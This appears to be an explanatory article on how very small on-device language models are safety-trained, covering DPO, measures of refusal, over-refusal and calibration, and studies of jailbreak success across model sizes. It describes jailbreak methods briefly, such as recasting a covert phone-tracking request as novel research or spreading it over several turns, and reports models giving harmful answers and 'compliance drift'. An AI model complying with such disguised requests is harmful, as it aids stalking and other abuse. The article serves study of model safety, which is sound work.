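# Safety training in very small on-device language models

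## What on-device models are and how they are trained to be safe

An on-device language model runs on the user's own phone, laptop or appliance and answers without sending the request to a server. With chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the user's text travels to a data center, where the company can filter it, look for misuse and swap in a corrected model. The company can't do any of this for a model running on a phone in airplane mode. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that powerful on-device models are hard to monitor. Whether such a model declines to help with a crime, or says that it does not know an answer, therefore depends largely on safety training, which follows the main training run and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly.

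A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine what text it produces. VentureBeat contrasts Google's Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million parameters, with many leading models, which have 70 billion or more. A very small model has fewer than 1 billion parameters and a small model has 1 to 5 billion, but usage varies. The Google engineer Brick (2026), in *From 46% to 90%*, calls everything under a billion "tiny", while the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, counts as "small" any model that fits in 8 GB of memory after compression. The dispute is over whether models with so few parameters can reliably refuse harmful requests and admit when they don't know something without becoming less useful.

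### Very small models in late 2026

Google released Gemma 3 270M in August 2025. It is still the company's base model for work at this size, because the Gemma 4 family, released in April 2026, starts at about 2 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025), 170 million of the model's 270 million parameters are in a lookup table that turns each of 256,000 possible word pieces into numbers. The other 100 million process those numbers.

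Liquid AI, an American company that specializes in compact models, released a 350-million-parameter model in March 2026 and a 230-million-parameter one in June. Alibaba makes Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is available on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 0.8B* page in a format that Google's phone software can load. The other models in this class are its predecessor Qwen3-0.6B, Meta's MobileLLM-R1, IBM's Granite 4.0-350M and the two smaller versions of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 (135 and 360 million parameters).

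Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* announcement compares several of these models on public tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The figures are percentages.

| Model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 71.7 | 20.3 | 25.4 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 77.0 | 20.0 | 30.6 |
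| Granite 4.0-350M | 53.5 | 12.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 59.9 | 37.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.5 | 14.0 | 23.9 |

GPQA questions have four options, and most of these models score little better than the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. The 230-million-parameter model follows instructions fairly well but knows very little, so users can easily ask it things it cannot answer. At this size, admitting ignorance is at least as pressing as refusing harmful requests.

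Developers mostly do not intend these models for open conversation. Lacombe and Kenealy say that Gemma 3 270M is not for complex chat and recommend it for sorting text, extracting names and routing queries. The programmer Willison (2025) found in *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* that the model could name the capital of France but failed to draw a pelican on a bicycle in about a dozen attempts.

Small models do better at narrow tasks after further training. Brick's talk describes FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model that turns a spoken or typed request into an action in an app, such as adding a calendar entry. The released model succeeded about 46% of the time. After fine-tuning on synthetic examples, it scored above 90% on eight of ten functions and in the 80s on the other two. The talk gives no details of the scoring, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the improvement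 itself. Google's Eloquent app runs two models of a few hundred million parameters each in sequence, one to transcribe speech and the other to remove the ums and ahs.

Users will rarely ask a calendar assistant for help with violence, but the same weights can also be used in a chatbot. Lacombe and Kenealy demonstrate a bedtime story generator, which produces free text for an audience that presumably includes children.

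### The larger models that phone makers build in

The assistant that comes with a new phone is usually much bigger. Gemini Nano, the model Google supplies through Android, had reached more than 140 million devices by April 2026 (McCullough, *Gemma 4*, 2026). Its next generation comes in two versions, a fast one built on Gemma 4 E2B and a more capable one built on E4B (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026). The "E" stands for "effective" (Willison, *Gemma 4*, 2026). Each layer of the network has its own extra lookup table, so the model stores more numbers than the label suggests.

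Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that the on-device model E2B can plan trips, suggest recipes and control smart-home devices on a Pixel 10 without a connection. Apple's standard on-device model has 3 billion parameters. A 20-billion-parameter version for Apple's best hardware keeps most of its weights in flash storage and activates 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time.

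These built-in models run on only some phones. In late August 2026 Google listed seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026). An app developer who wants to reach older or cheaper phones has to ship a model inside the app, where very small models have an advantage. Google's software for running such models supports more than 2.7 billion devices, by Brick's count. Liquid AI's 350-million-parameter model runs on an iPhone 13 Mini and a Pixel 6a.

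### How much memory a model needs

Most models store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 270 million weights takes 540 MB. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model takes 135 MB. A copy quantized with a given method and number of bits is a build, and two builds of the same model may behave differently.

Actual files are larger than these estimates because 4-bit formats usually keep some values at higher precision. The 230-million-parameter model should take 115 MB at 4 bits, but Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M-ONNX* page lists about 200 MB. Running a model also takes working memory, which Solaiman and colleagues estimate adds around 20% to the memory needed for the weights.

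Memory measurements on actual devices vary widely. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* announcement reports peak memory use for its 350-million-parameter model ranging from 56 MB on an iPhone 13 Mini to 1 GB on Apple's M5 Max computer chip. The 56 MB figure is for an 8-bit build, whose weights alone should take 350 MB, so it cannot include all the memory the model uses. The 1 GB figure is for a 16-bit build and is closer to the calculated memory use.

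Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on phone models, suggests that an app can count on about 2 GB of memory on a phone with 8 GB. The system may shut down an app that uses more. This limit is one practitioner's rule of thumb. After the 20% allowance, 2 GB holds roughly 830 million weights at 16 bits, or 3.3 billion at 4 bits. So the whole very small class fits with little or no compression, while a small model fits only after heavy compression. The Decoder puts a quantized E2B at about 1.3 GB, which is within the limit, and E4B at about 2.5 GB, which is over it. A phone maker can use the larger model because the system loads it for all apps.

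The memory limit is not about to rise. The engineer notes that the Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro, and The Next Web's *Pixel 11 puts Gemini in the operating system* quotes Google's Rick Osterloh on a shortage of memory chips. Compression, however, lets larger models fit on phones. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to little more than one bit per weight. At 3.9 GB, it is nearly twice the engineer's 2 GB but fits on an iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 GB of memory.

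### From pretraining to preference training

Every chat model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Liquid AI trained its 230-million-parameter model on 19 trillion tokens, more than 80,000 for each parameter. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper, and it has no settled habit of declining requests.

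The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts, pair each one with the reply they want, and adjust the weights to make each token of that reply more likely. To teach refusal, the prompt might be "How do I put a tracking app on my girlfriend's phone without her noticing?" and the reply "I can't help with tracking someone in secret. If you're worried about her, I can help you think about how to raise it." To teach abstention, which means saying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer likely to be wrong, the prompt might be "Who was the village doctor in Ellon, Scotland, in 1911?" and the reply "I don't know. Local directories from that year may list the name."

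The second example is harder to write than the first. The refusal is a good reply for a model of any size, but "I don't know" is good only if the model lacks the fact, so developers first have to find out which questions their model gets right. If they attach "I don't know" to questions it can answer, they train it to withhold knowledge.

The third stage, preference training, uses comparisons. For one prompt there are two replies and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on people's choices, so that it gives a higher score to the kind of reply that people prefer. The chat model then writes replies, and training shifts its weights to increase

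average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, training tends to find odd replies that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. Write π for the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ for the probability that the starting model gives to it. For each pair, DPO reduces the loss

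−log σ( β × [ log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take the tracking-app question, with the refusal as the better reply and a set of instructions as the worse one. At the start π equals π₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that training makes the refusal twice as likely as before and the instructions half as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the gap between the two replies counts. The loss also falls if both become less likely, provided that the worse one drops further, so DPO does not by itself guarantee that the refusal becomes more common.

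The same method can teach a model not to refuse harmless requests. For "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program, the better reply gives the command and the worse one is an apologetic refusal. The developer chooses the balance between pairs that teach refusing and pairs that teach answering, whatever the size of the model.

Liquid AI trained its 230-million-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on several kinds of task. The fine-tuning stage included distillation, which means training a smaller student model on the outputs or probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher was the company's 350-million-parameter model.

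So the full sequence of training stages is feasible well below 1 billion parameters, but that doesn't show how much of the training is for safety. Liquid AI's announcement doesn't mention refusal examples, and none of its ten benchmarks measures refusal. For its much larger models, Apple describes safety training in many languages, attack testing refined by native speakers, and separate guardrail models.

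### Measuring refusal and honesty

A refusal is a reply that declines a request as harmful, like the reply about the tracking app. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, often because its wording resembles that of a harmful one. Answering the Python question with an apology would be an example. A direct request asks plainly for something harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past the safety training, for instance by presenting the tracking-app question as research for a novel.

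Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered in a way a human or automated judge considered harmful. If a model receives 100 such requests, refuses 40, gives harmful answers to 35 and produces nonsense for 25, its attack success rate is 35% and its refusal rate is 40%. The two rates don't add up to 100% because nonsense replies count toward neither.

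Researchers measure honesty by calibration as well as by abstention. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each is well calibrated if 80 are correct and overconfident if only 50 are. The confidence can be a figure the model states or one researchers compute from its token probabilities, and the two can differ.

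Scoring refusals by hand is slow, so many studies automate it. Keyword matching takes the least computation. A program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any reply containing one as a refusal and any other reply as a successful attack. The alternative is a judge model, usually a much larger language model, which receives the request, the reply and written criteria, and returns a label or a score. Four possible replies to the tracking-app question show where the two methods give different results.

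| Reply | Keyword matching | A careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I'm sorry you're worried. Here is how to install it: ..." | Refusal | Harmful answer |
| "That would be stalking. Talk to her instead." | Harmful answer | Refusal |
| "The phone is the app of the phone." | Harmful answer | Neither |

The last row matters most for very small models because they produce more garbled text than large ones. Keyword matching counts this text as a successful attack, so the models look more dangerous than they are. A judge that can only choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" groups garbled text with deliberate refusals, which can make a model look safe when it can barely form a sentence.

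Judge models also make obvious errors, and changing the judge or its criteria can change the measured attack success rate even when the tested model stays the same. Careful researchers have people label a sample of the replies, then report how often the judge agrees with those labels. Attack success rates from two studies with different judges can't be reliably compared, even when both studies tested the same model.

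## Four views on what limits the safety of very small models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that small models are more likely than large ones to answer a plainly worded harmful request. Researchers and developers disagree about why this happens and how much it matters. Some attribute it to the models' size, others to their training. A third group would leave refusal to a separate filter, and a fourth doubts that very small models can do much harm.

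Almost none of these people write only about models below 1 billion parameters, so applying their arguments to very small models is often an inference. They also don't set out their reasoning formally, so it is arranged below as numbered premises.

### The capacity view

People who blame size start from the difficulty of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Violent words are not a reliable sign of harm, since "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless and the question about secretly tracking a girlfriend's phone is harmful without containing any.

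1. A model refuses reliably only if it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, including requests unlike any in its training.
2. This takes some understanding of what the user wants and could do with the answer. A list of suspicious words is not enough.
3. That understanding grows with size, and below some minimum size a model has too little of it.
4. Very small models are below the minimum.

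Safety training can make a very small model refuse more often, but it cannot make the model refuse reliably, and some of the extra refusals will be of harmless requests.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models below about 4 billion parameters "may lack the capacity to fully generalize safety principles". The smallest model in the study has 0.8 billion parameters, so the study provides no direct evidence about models the size of Gemma 3 270M.

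A related argument is that small models have less general ability to spare than large ones. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They say that refusal training often makes a model worse at general tasks, which is "particularly problematic for SLMs [small language models] given their already limited model capacity."

The two arguments have different consequences. If the model lacks understanding, more refusal training will not supply it, but if it lacks capacity, a developer can free some by giving up other skills. A calendar assistant does not need to write poems, so it could in principle refuse better than a general chatbot of the same size.

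Premise 2 may be too strong. Many plainly harmful requests resemble one another, and a model could learn to decline them without understanding why they are harmful. Understanding matters more when the user disguises the request, but in those cases it also helps the attacker. According to Wang and colleagues, much of small models' resistance to elaborate jailbreaks comes from their failure to follow the instructions. The models give irrelevant replies, which are no use to the attacker.

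### The training view

Wang and colleagues tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters and concluded that vulnerability to jailbreaks is "closely related to training details". They reject size as the main explanation, and other researchers support their case.

1. A model learns to refuse from examples, so its refusals depend on what those examples cover.
2. Models of about the same size differ greatly in how well they refuse, so something other than size must explain much of the difference.
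3. Developers of small models often train for helpfulness in ways that leave out refusal or wear it away.

So better data and methods could make a very small model refuse reliably, and the weak refusals of current models reflect their developers' choices.

In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) use results from 13 models below 4 billion parameters to argue for premise 2. They say that parameter size "is not the primary factor", because three models of around 1 billion parameters responded very differently to direct requests. But they also report a clearer advantage for larger models under jailbreaks, which gives the capacity view some support.

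Premise 3 follows from how preference training works. If the better reply in every DPO pair is a helpful answer, nothing in the data rewards a refusal. Wang and colleagues think this may explain a pattern they call "compliance drift", in which a model starts to refuse and then does what the user asked. They see a similar danger in distillation. A student model trained to copy a teacher's worked solutions, with no refusals among them, may learn to start solving whatever the user asks. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of models from 3 to 235 billion parameters, also warns that distillation and other post-training may systematically weaken safety.

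*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers to remove their existing safety training, then tried to rebuild it with an automated process that improves the model over repeated rounds, without the usual collection of human-labeled examples. Starting from a stripped model makes it easier to see what the new training contributes. The researchers report that safety improved while the models stayed competitive on helpfulness.

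However, these premises don't fully support the conclusion. Training could explain most of the differences among small models even if size limits how safe any of them can be, with the best-trained models coming closest to that limit. Wang and colleagues also describe their analysis of causes as "largely observational". Developers rarely publish their full recipes, so two models that differ in training usually differ in other ways too. A cleaner test would give one very small model several training sets, then give the same training set to models of several sizes.

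### The outside-safeguards view

Both of these views assume that the model itself has to refuse harmful requests. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) argue instead in *LiteLMGuard* that "safety mechanisms must be independent of the SLM".

1. An app developer cannot rely on a downloaded model's own refusals. Quantization may weaken them, and an attacker can publish a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.
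2. A filter only has to decide whether a request should go through. This is easier than answering the request, so a much smaller model can do it.
3. The filter can run on the device, in front of any language model, without sending the user's text to a server.

So the language model need not refuse harmful requests, provided that the filter stops them first.

Nakka and colleagues worry about someone who downloads a model with weak refusals, discovers that it will answer almost anything without a jailbreak, and keeps asking. To filter requests, they trained a classifier with 15 million parameters to separate those the model should answer from those it shouldn't. They first tried keyword lists, but these didn't capture the meaning of requests and failed when the wording varied. They rule out server-based guard models because sending the text to a server would give up the privacy of an on-device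 model.

Meta takes a milder position. On its *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page, which covers models of about 1 and 3 billion parameters, it says that language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". Meta trains these models to refuse and treats guard models as an additional layer. For phones, it recommends Llama Guard 3-1B or a version optimized for mobile devices. The standard version has about 1 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Gemma 3 270M, so an app that pairs the two could use more memory for the guard than for the model it protects.

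Premise 2 is a problem for the capacity view. If a classifier with 15 million parameters can separate harmful from harmless requests, a model with 270 million should have enough capacity to do the same. A defender could reply that the classifier has only one task and no other skills to lose. That reply preserves the argument that small models have limited room, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that recognizing harm takes billions of parameters. The strength of the objection depends heavily on how well the classifier handles requests unlike those in its training data, which Nakka and colleagues acknowledge it may misjudge.

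This kind of filter also doesn't make the model more honest. The question about the village doctor in Ellon is harmless, so the filter lets it through, and the model may still invent a name. A filter built into one app doesn't protect people who run the same weights in another.

### The low-stakes view

The case for worrying less rests on a comparison with what is already available.

1. The risk that matters is the risk a release adds to what people can already do.
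2. Anyone can already download larger and more capable open-weight models.
3. Less capable models know less that would help someone cause serious harm.
4. Safety training takes effort and can make a model less useful.

So heavy safety training is a poor bargain for a very small model.

Google's Gemma team has made the first two points repeatedly. *Gemma* (2024), its report on the first models in the series, says that their release would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", given the larger systems already accessible. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeats this judgment for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and adds, as a rule of thumb, that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about less capable ones. Meta reasons similarly, describing its 1- and 3-billion-parameter models as "smaller and less capable" than Llama 3.1 and applying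 the results of weapons and hacking tests on much larger models to them. If the argument holds at these sizes, it should hold even more strongly below 1 billion parameters.

But neither company draws the full conclusion. Both train their models to refuse, and in 2024 the Gemma team said it emphasized safety because it could not undo a release. The companies endorse the weaker principle that precautions should be in proportion to risk. Premise 4 comes from Shi and colleagues, who call extensive refusal training impractical for small models and look for a less demanding method. Their method teaches the model to reason about safety only when a request resembles the jailbreaks that usually fool it, and to answer or refuse everything else directly. The argument for light safety training therefore combines premises from people who do not accept its conclusion.

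Premise 3 fits some harms much better than others. Someone planning an attack needs accurate information, so a model that lacks it is of little use to them. But a model needs no rare knowledge to encourage self-harm or put sexual content in a child's bedtime story, and its medical advice is more harmful when it lacks accurate information. Google's safety policies for Gemma 3 cover all of these harms. The comparison with larger models is also weaker here, because a child using a story app is not choosing among open-weight models.

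A model's access to tools can matter as much as its knowledge. Wang and colleagues point out that phones often connect on-device models to tools and system functions, so a successful jailbreak could compromise the device. A 270-million-parameter model that can send messages may be able to do damage that a far more knowledgeable chatbot without such access could not.

### Which views are compatible

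The capacity and training views contradict each other less than they seem to. Deniz and colleagues accept both, at different sizes. They say that above about 4 billion parameters, how developers train a model matters more than its size. Shi and colleagues also combine the two views, proposing better training as the answer to limited capacity. The two sides disagree mainly about models below the supposed minimum size, which include every very small model. Supporters of the training view expect good training to produce reliable refusals in these models, while supporters of the capacity view do not.

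A filter outside the model is an obvious safeguard if very small models cannot learn to refuse, and it can still serve as a second layer if they can. Yi and colleagues, for example, blame training but also recommend filters. Wang and colleagues found outside defenses inconsistent and urge developers to build safety into the model.

The low-stakes view is about whether weak refusals matter, so it is compatible with any account of what causes them. But it conflicts with the case that Nakka and colleagues make for their filter. They call the severity of their scenario "very high" because so many people own smartphones and use AI, while Google considers how much one more model adds to what those people can already get. Both could be right about their own question, since a model could reach a billion phones and give almost none of their owners a new way to cause harm.

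### What to expect if each view is right

The table shows what each of the four views implies about regulation and about the questions on which the views can be tested. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from a view's premises but not stated by its holders. All the entries on honesty are inferred, because the arguments above are mainly about harmful requests.

| | Capacity | Training | Outside safeguards | Low stakes |
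|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Safety improves with size up to a minimum of about 4 billion parameters | Size matters much less than data and methods | The filter's quality matters more than the language model's size | Smaller models add less danger |
| Over-refusal | More refusal training causes more over-refusal, especially in the smallest models* | Examples of harmless requests that look harmful keep it low* | It depends on the filter's mistakes* | It often costs more than the harm that refusals prevent* |
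| Honesty | Very small models judge their own knowledge poorly* | They can learn to abstain if the examples match what they know* | A filter on requests does not help* | Everyday errors matter more than dangerous knowledge* |
| Distillation | Students learn poorly from teachers far more capable than they are | Safety carries over only if the teaching data covers it | Lost refusals matter little while the filter works* | It matters mainly if it passes on dangerous knowledge* |
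| Quantization | Fewer bits leave less capacity, so refusal weakens* | Holders disagree: Yi and colleagues suspect harm, Wang and colleagues expect a slight benefit | It can weaken refusal, but a separate filter still works | Even if refusal weakens, the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal* |
| Regulation | Restrict what very small models may do, and don't rely on their refusals* | Set safety standards for developers and require adversarial testing | Put duties on whoever builds the app or device* | Keep requirements light for very small models* |

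## Whether refusal depends on model size or on training

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then decline. The view that refusal depends on model size is mostly about recognition. If declining takes little capacity, a developer could teach even a very small model to say "I can't help with that", but teaching it which requests to refuse would be harder.

### What declining takes

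Refusing seems simple for larger models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 1.1 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then took the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had no safety training, and made each reply start with a refusal phrase. Without the phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, compared with 2.1% when its replies had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The same phrase cut Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. With "I apologize" alone, both models still gave harmful answers to about 14% of the requests.

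The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening words. Qi and colleagues found that it mostly changes those words. On a set of harmful answers, they compared the models' token-by-token predictions before and after safety training. The predictions differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

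Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal. They used two pairs of models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and each pair had a safety-trained model and a matching model without that training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other and counted how many harmful requests it then refused. They tested it on three sets of 30 requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had originally answered.

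A network of this kind alternates between attention weights, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward weights, which process each token separately. Copying the feed-forward weights produced 63 refusals out of 90 in the first pair and 42 in the second, while copying the attention weights produced 17 and 5. This difference may be partly because Llama 3.1 8B has about four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. When the researchers copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful single block in all six searches. But a set of six blocks often did better than the full seven or eight, so refusal is concentrated in the middle layers but not confined to them.

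Zong and colleagues also cite earlier work that traced safety to about 3% of a model's parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 210 million parameters, about twice the 100 million that Gemma 3 270M has for processing text. Refusal would therefore take up much of a very small model's capacity if it needs a fixed number of parameters, but little if it needs a fixed share. Neither study tested a model small enough to tell which is true.

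*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that declining and recognizing are separate. Joad and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on prompts that a model should decline and on harmless prompts. Subtracting the average activity on the harmless prompts from the average on the others gives a direction, and adding this direction to the model's activity during a reply makes the model refuse more. They computed 11 such directions, for categories such as hate speech, crime, incomplete questions and tasks that a chatbot cannot perform. Many were clearly different from one another, although earlier researchers had argued that a single direction controls refusal.

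Adding any of these directions had almost the same effect, however. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions change how readily the model refuses, but they don't help it tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Joad and colleagues also cite work suggesting that models represent harmfulness in earlier layers, before they select a reply.

If very small models work the same way, then with training they should be able to refuse plainly worded harmful requests about as often as larger models do. They should fall behind when the harm is harder to see.

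### Direct requests to very small models

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest test of the first prediction. They tested 59 chat models from 15 families, including 12 models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Each model received 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories, through 12 types of attack, one of which was simply the direct request. A 13-billion-parameter classifier labeled every reply as harmful or not. In earlier tests, its labels had matched human labels 93% of the time.

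Of the 59 models in the study, 61% had an average attack success rate above 40%, and 22 gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct requests. The share that did so was about the same among the very small models (5 of 12, or 42%) as among the larger ones (17 of 47, or 36%).

The table lists the very small models by how many of the 70 direct requests they answered harmfully. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

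| Model | Harmful answers (of 70) | Attack success rate, direct requests | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 7 | 0.100 | 44.3 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8 | 0.114 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 9 | 0.129 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9 | 0.129 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25 | 0.357 | 44.6 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 33 | 0.471 | 29.3 |
| SmolLM-135M | 34 | 0.486 | 28.3 |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 37 | 0.529 | 26.8 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 37 | 0.529 | 32.8 |
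| PhoneLM-0.5B | 39 | 0.557 | not given |
| H2O-Danube3-500M | 44 | 0.629 | 26.3 |
| SmolLM-360M | 48 | 0.686 | 34.2 |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues included two large models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to 13 and 14 of the direct requests. Four of the very small models gave fewer than 10 harmful answers. Models with about 500 million parameters gave between 7 and 44, so something other than size explains most of that spread.

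Seventy questions is not many, and the figures are less precise than three decimal places suggest. The standard error of a share p measured on n questions is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

Gemma 3 270M gave harmful answers to 9 of the 70 questions, and the standard error of that share is about 4 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on each side runs from about 5% to 21%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a 95% range of 7% to 23%. For SmolLM2-135M, with 33 harmful answers, the range is 36% to 59%. These ranges are far apart, so the difference between the two models is real. But Gemma 3 1B gave 16 harmful answers, which is not enough evidence to tell whether it is really worse than the smaller Gemma 3 270M. Wang and colleagues ran everything five times, which smooths out randomness in the replies but doesn't add any questions. They also tested the models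 on the direct requests from five other collections, each with between 50 and 520 requests, and found much the same division between strong and weak models.

The rates also depend on what counts as harmful. Yi and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on direct requests from five collections, using a different judge. Their average for Llama 3.2 1B was 2.0%, while Wang and colleagues measured 21.4% for the same model. Wang's categories include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which Meta may never have trained its model to refuse. The two studies agree more on which models are weak than on the exact rates. TinyLlama 1.1B did badly in both, at 63.8% and 71.4%.

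Yi and colleagues report 7.9% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only very small model in their study. Together, the two studies give good reason to think that a model with half a billion parameters can keep its rate of harmful answers to plainly worded requests low, and the result for Gemma 3 270M suggests that a model about half that size can too. Neither study shows how often the models refused, because a judge that only separates harmful from harmless replies also counts nonsense as harmless.

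### Size and general ability

Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare attack success with several properties of the models. The method ranks the models on two variables and measures how closely the rankings agree. A value of +1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

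| | Direct requests | Multi-turn jailbreak | Average of all 12 attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.21 | +0.41* | +0.11 |
| Amount of training text | −0.49* | +0.14 | −0.24 |
| General ability (MMLU) | −0.71* | +0.54* | −0.33 |

Model size barely correlates with the average. Larger models are slightly safer on direct requests, but the correlation of −0.21 could be chance. With 59 models, it is compatible with true values from about −0.44 to +0.05, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit from size. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and seven of them are successive versions of TinyLlama.

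Comparisons within families are also inconsistent. The larger model gave harmful answers to a greater share of direct requests in Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM and MobiLlama, and to a smaller share in Qwen3, PhoneLM and H2O-Danube3. The biggest change was in StableLM 2, where the rate fell from 75.7% at 1.6 billion parameters to 18.6% at 12 billion. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models in a family absorb safety training better, but several of their other families show no such pattern. Yi and colleagues also found mixed results. Their rate for direct requests fell from 7.9% to 0.8% between the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but rose from 2.0% to 4.7% between the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

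The correlation with general ability is much stronger, as one would expect if recognizing harm is the hard part of refusing. A model that understands more of what it reads should spot more harmful requests. Larger models tend to score higher on MMLU, so size could still help indirectly. If this explanation is right, improving a small model's ability through better or longer training would bring some of the same benefit.

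However, the −0.71 correlation may be due in large part to who made the models. In the table of very small models, every MMLU score of 35 or more belongs to an Alibaba model. The other scores are between 26 and 35, not far above guessing. Alibaba may do more safety training than the makers of SmolLM and MobiLlama, as well as building more knowledgeable models. The correlation with the amount of training text has the same problem, because companies that can afford to train on trillions of tokens can also afford to collect examples of refusals. Wang and colleagues took the MMLU scores from the developers' own papers and model pages, which adds some noise.

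Comparing models of similar ability helps to separate the two explanations. Qwen1.5-0.5B, which scores 35.0 on MMLU, gave harmful answers to 8 of the 70 direct requests, while StableLM 2 1.6B Chat, which scores 41.6, gave 53. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B come from the same company and have similar sizes and MMLU scores, but the older model gave 9 harmful answers and the newer one gave 25. Gemma 3 270M, which has no MMLU score in the study, gave only 9 harmful answers even though it scored 29% on a test of mostly four-option school science questions, little better than guessing.

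A model can have very little knowledge and still rarely give harmful answers to direct requests, while a more knowledgeable model can give harmful answers to most of them. General ability may help a model avoid harmful answers to requests this direct, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. This supports the objection that a model can learn to decline plainly harmful requests without understanding them.

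The breakdown by subject gives mixed evidence on whether models rely on alarming words to recognize harmful requests. Across all models and attacks, the attack success rate was 61% for government decision-making and 56% for political lobbying, compared with 30% for hate speech, which fits that idea. But the rate was 60% for illegal activity, and it was lowest, at 17.5%, for health advice, which people usually ask for in ordinary language. Each figure is based on five questions, and Wang and colleagues trust only the broad difference between the highest and lowest groups.

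### When a model fails to understand the attack

The positive correlations for the multi-turn jailbreak, which spreads the request over a conversation, do not show that larger and more capable models are less safe, because a model can give few harmful answers under this jailbreak and still give many when asked directly. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of MobiLlama gave harmful answers to 37 of the 70 direct requests, but to only 1 when the same requests came through the jailbreak. For the version with about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers were 45 and 6.

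Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had failed to follow the conversation. To check, they had another model score each reply's relevance to the goal of the attack from 1 to 3. The model families that best resisted complicated attacks had the lowest relevance scores, and their scores dropped the most between direct requests and jailbreaks. Their replies were off-topic, and the harmfulness judge counted them as safe.

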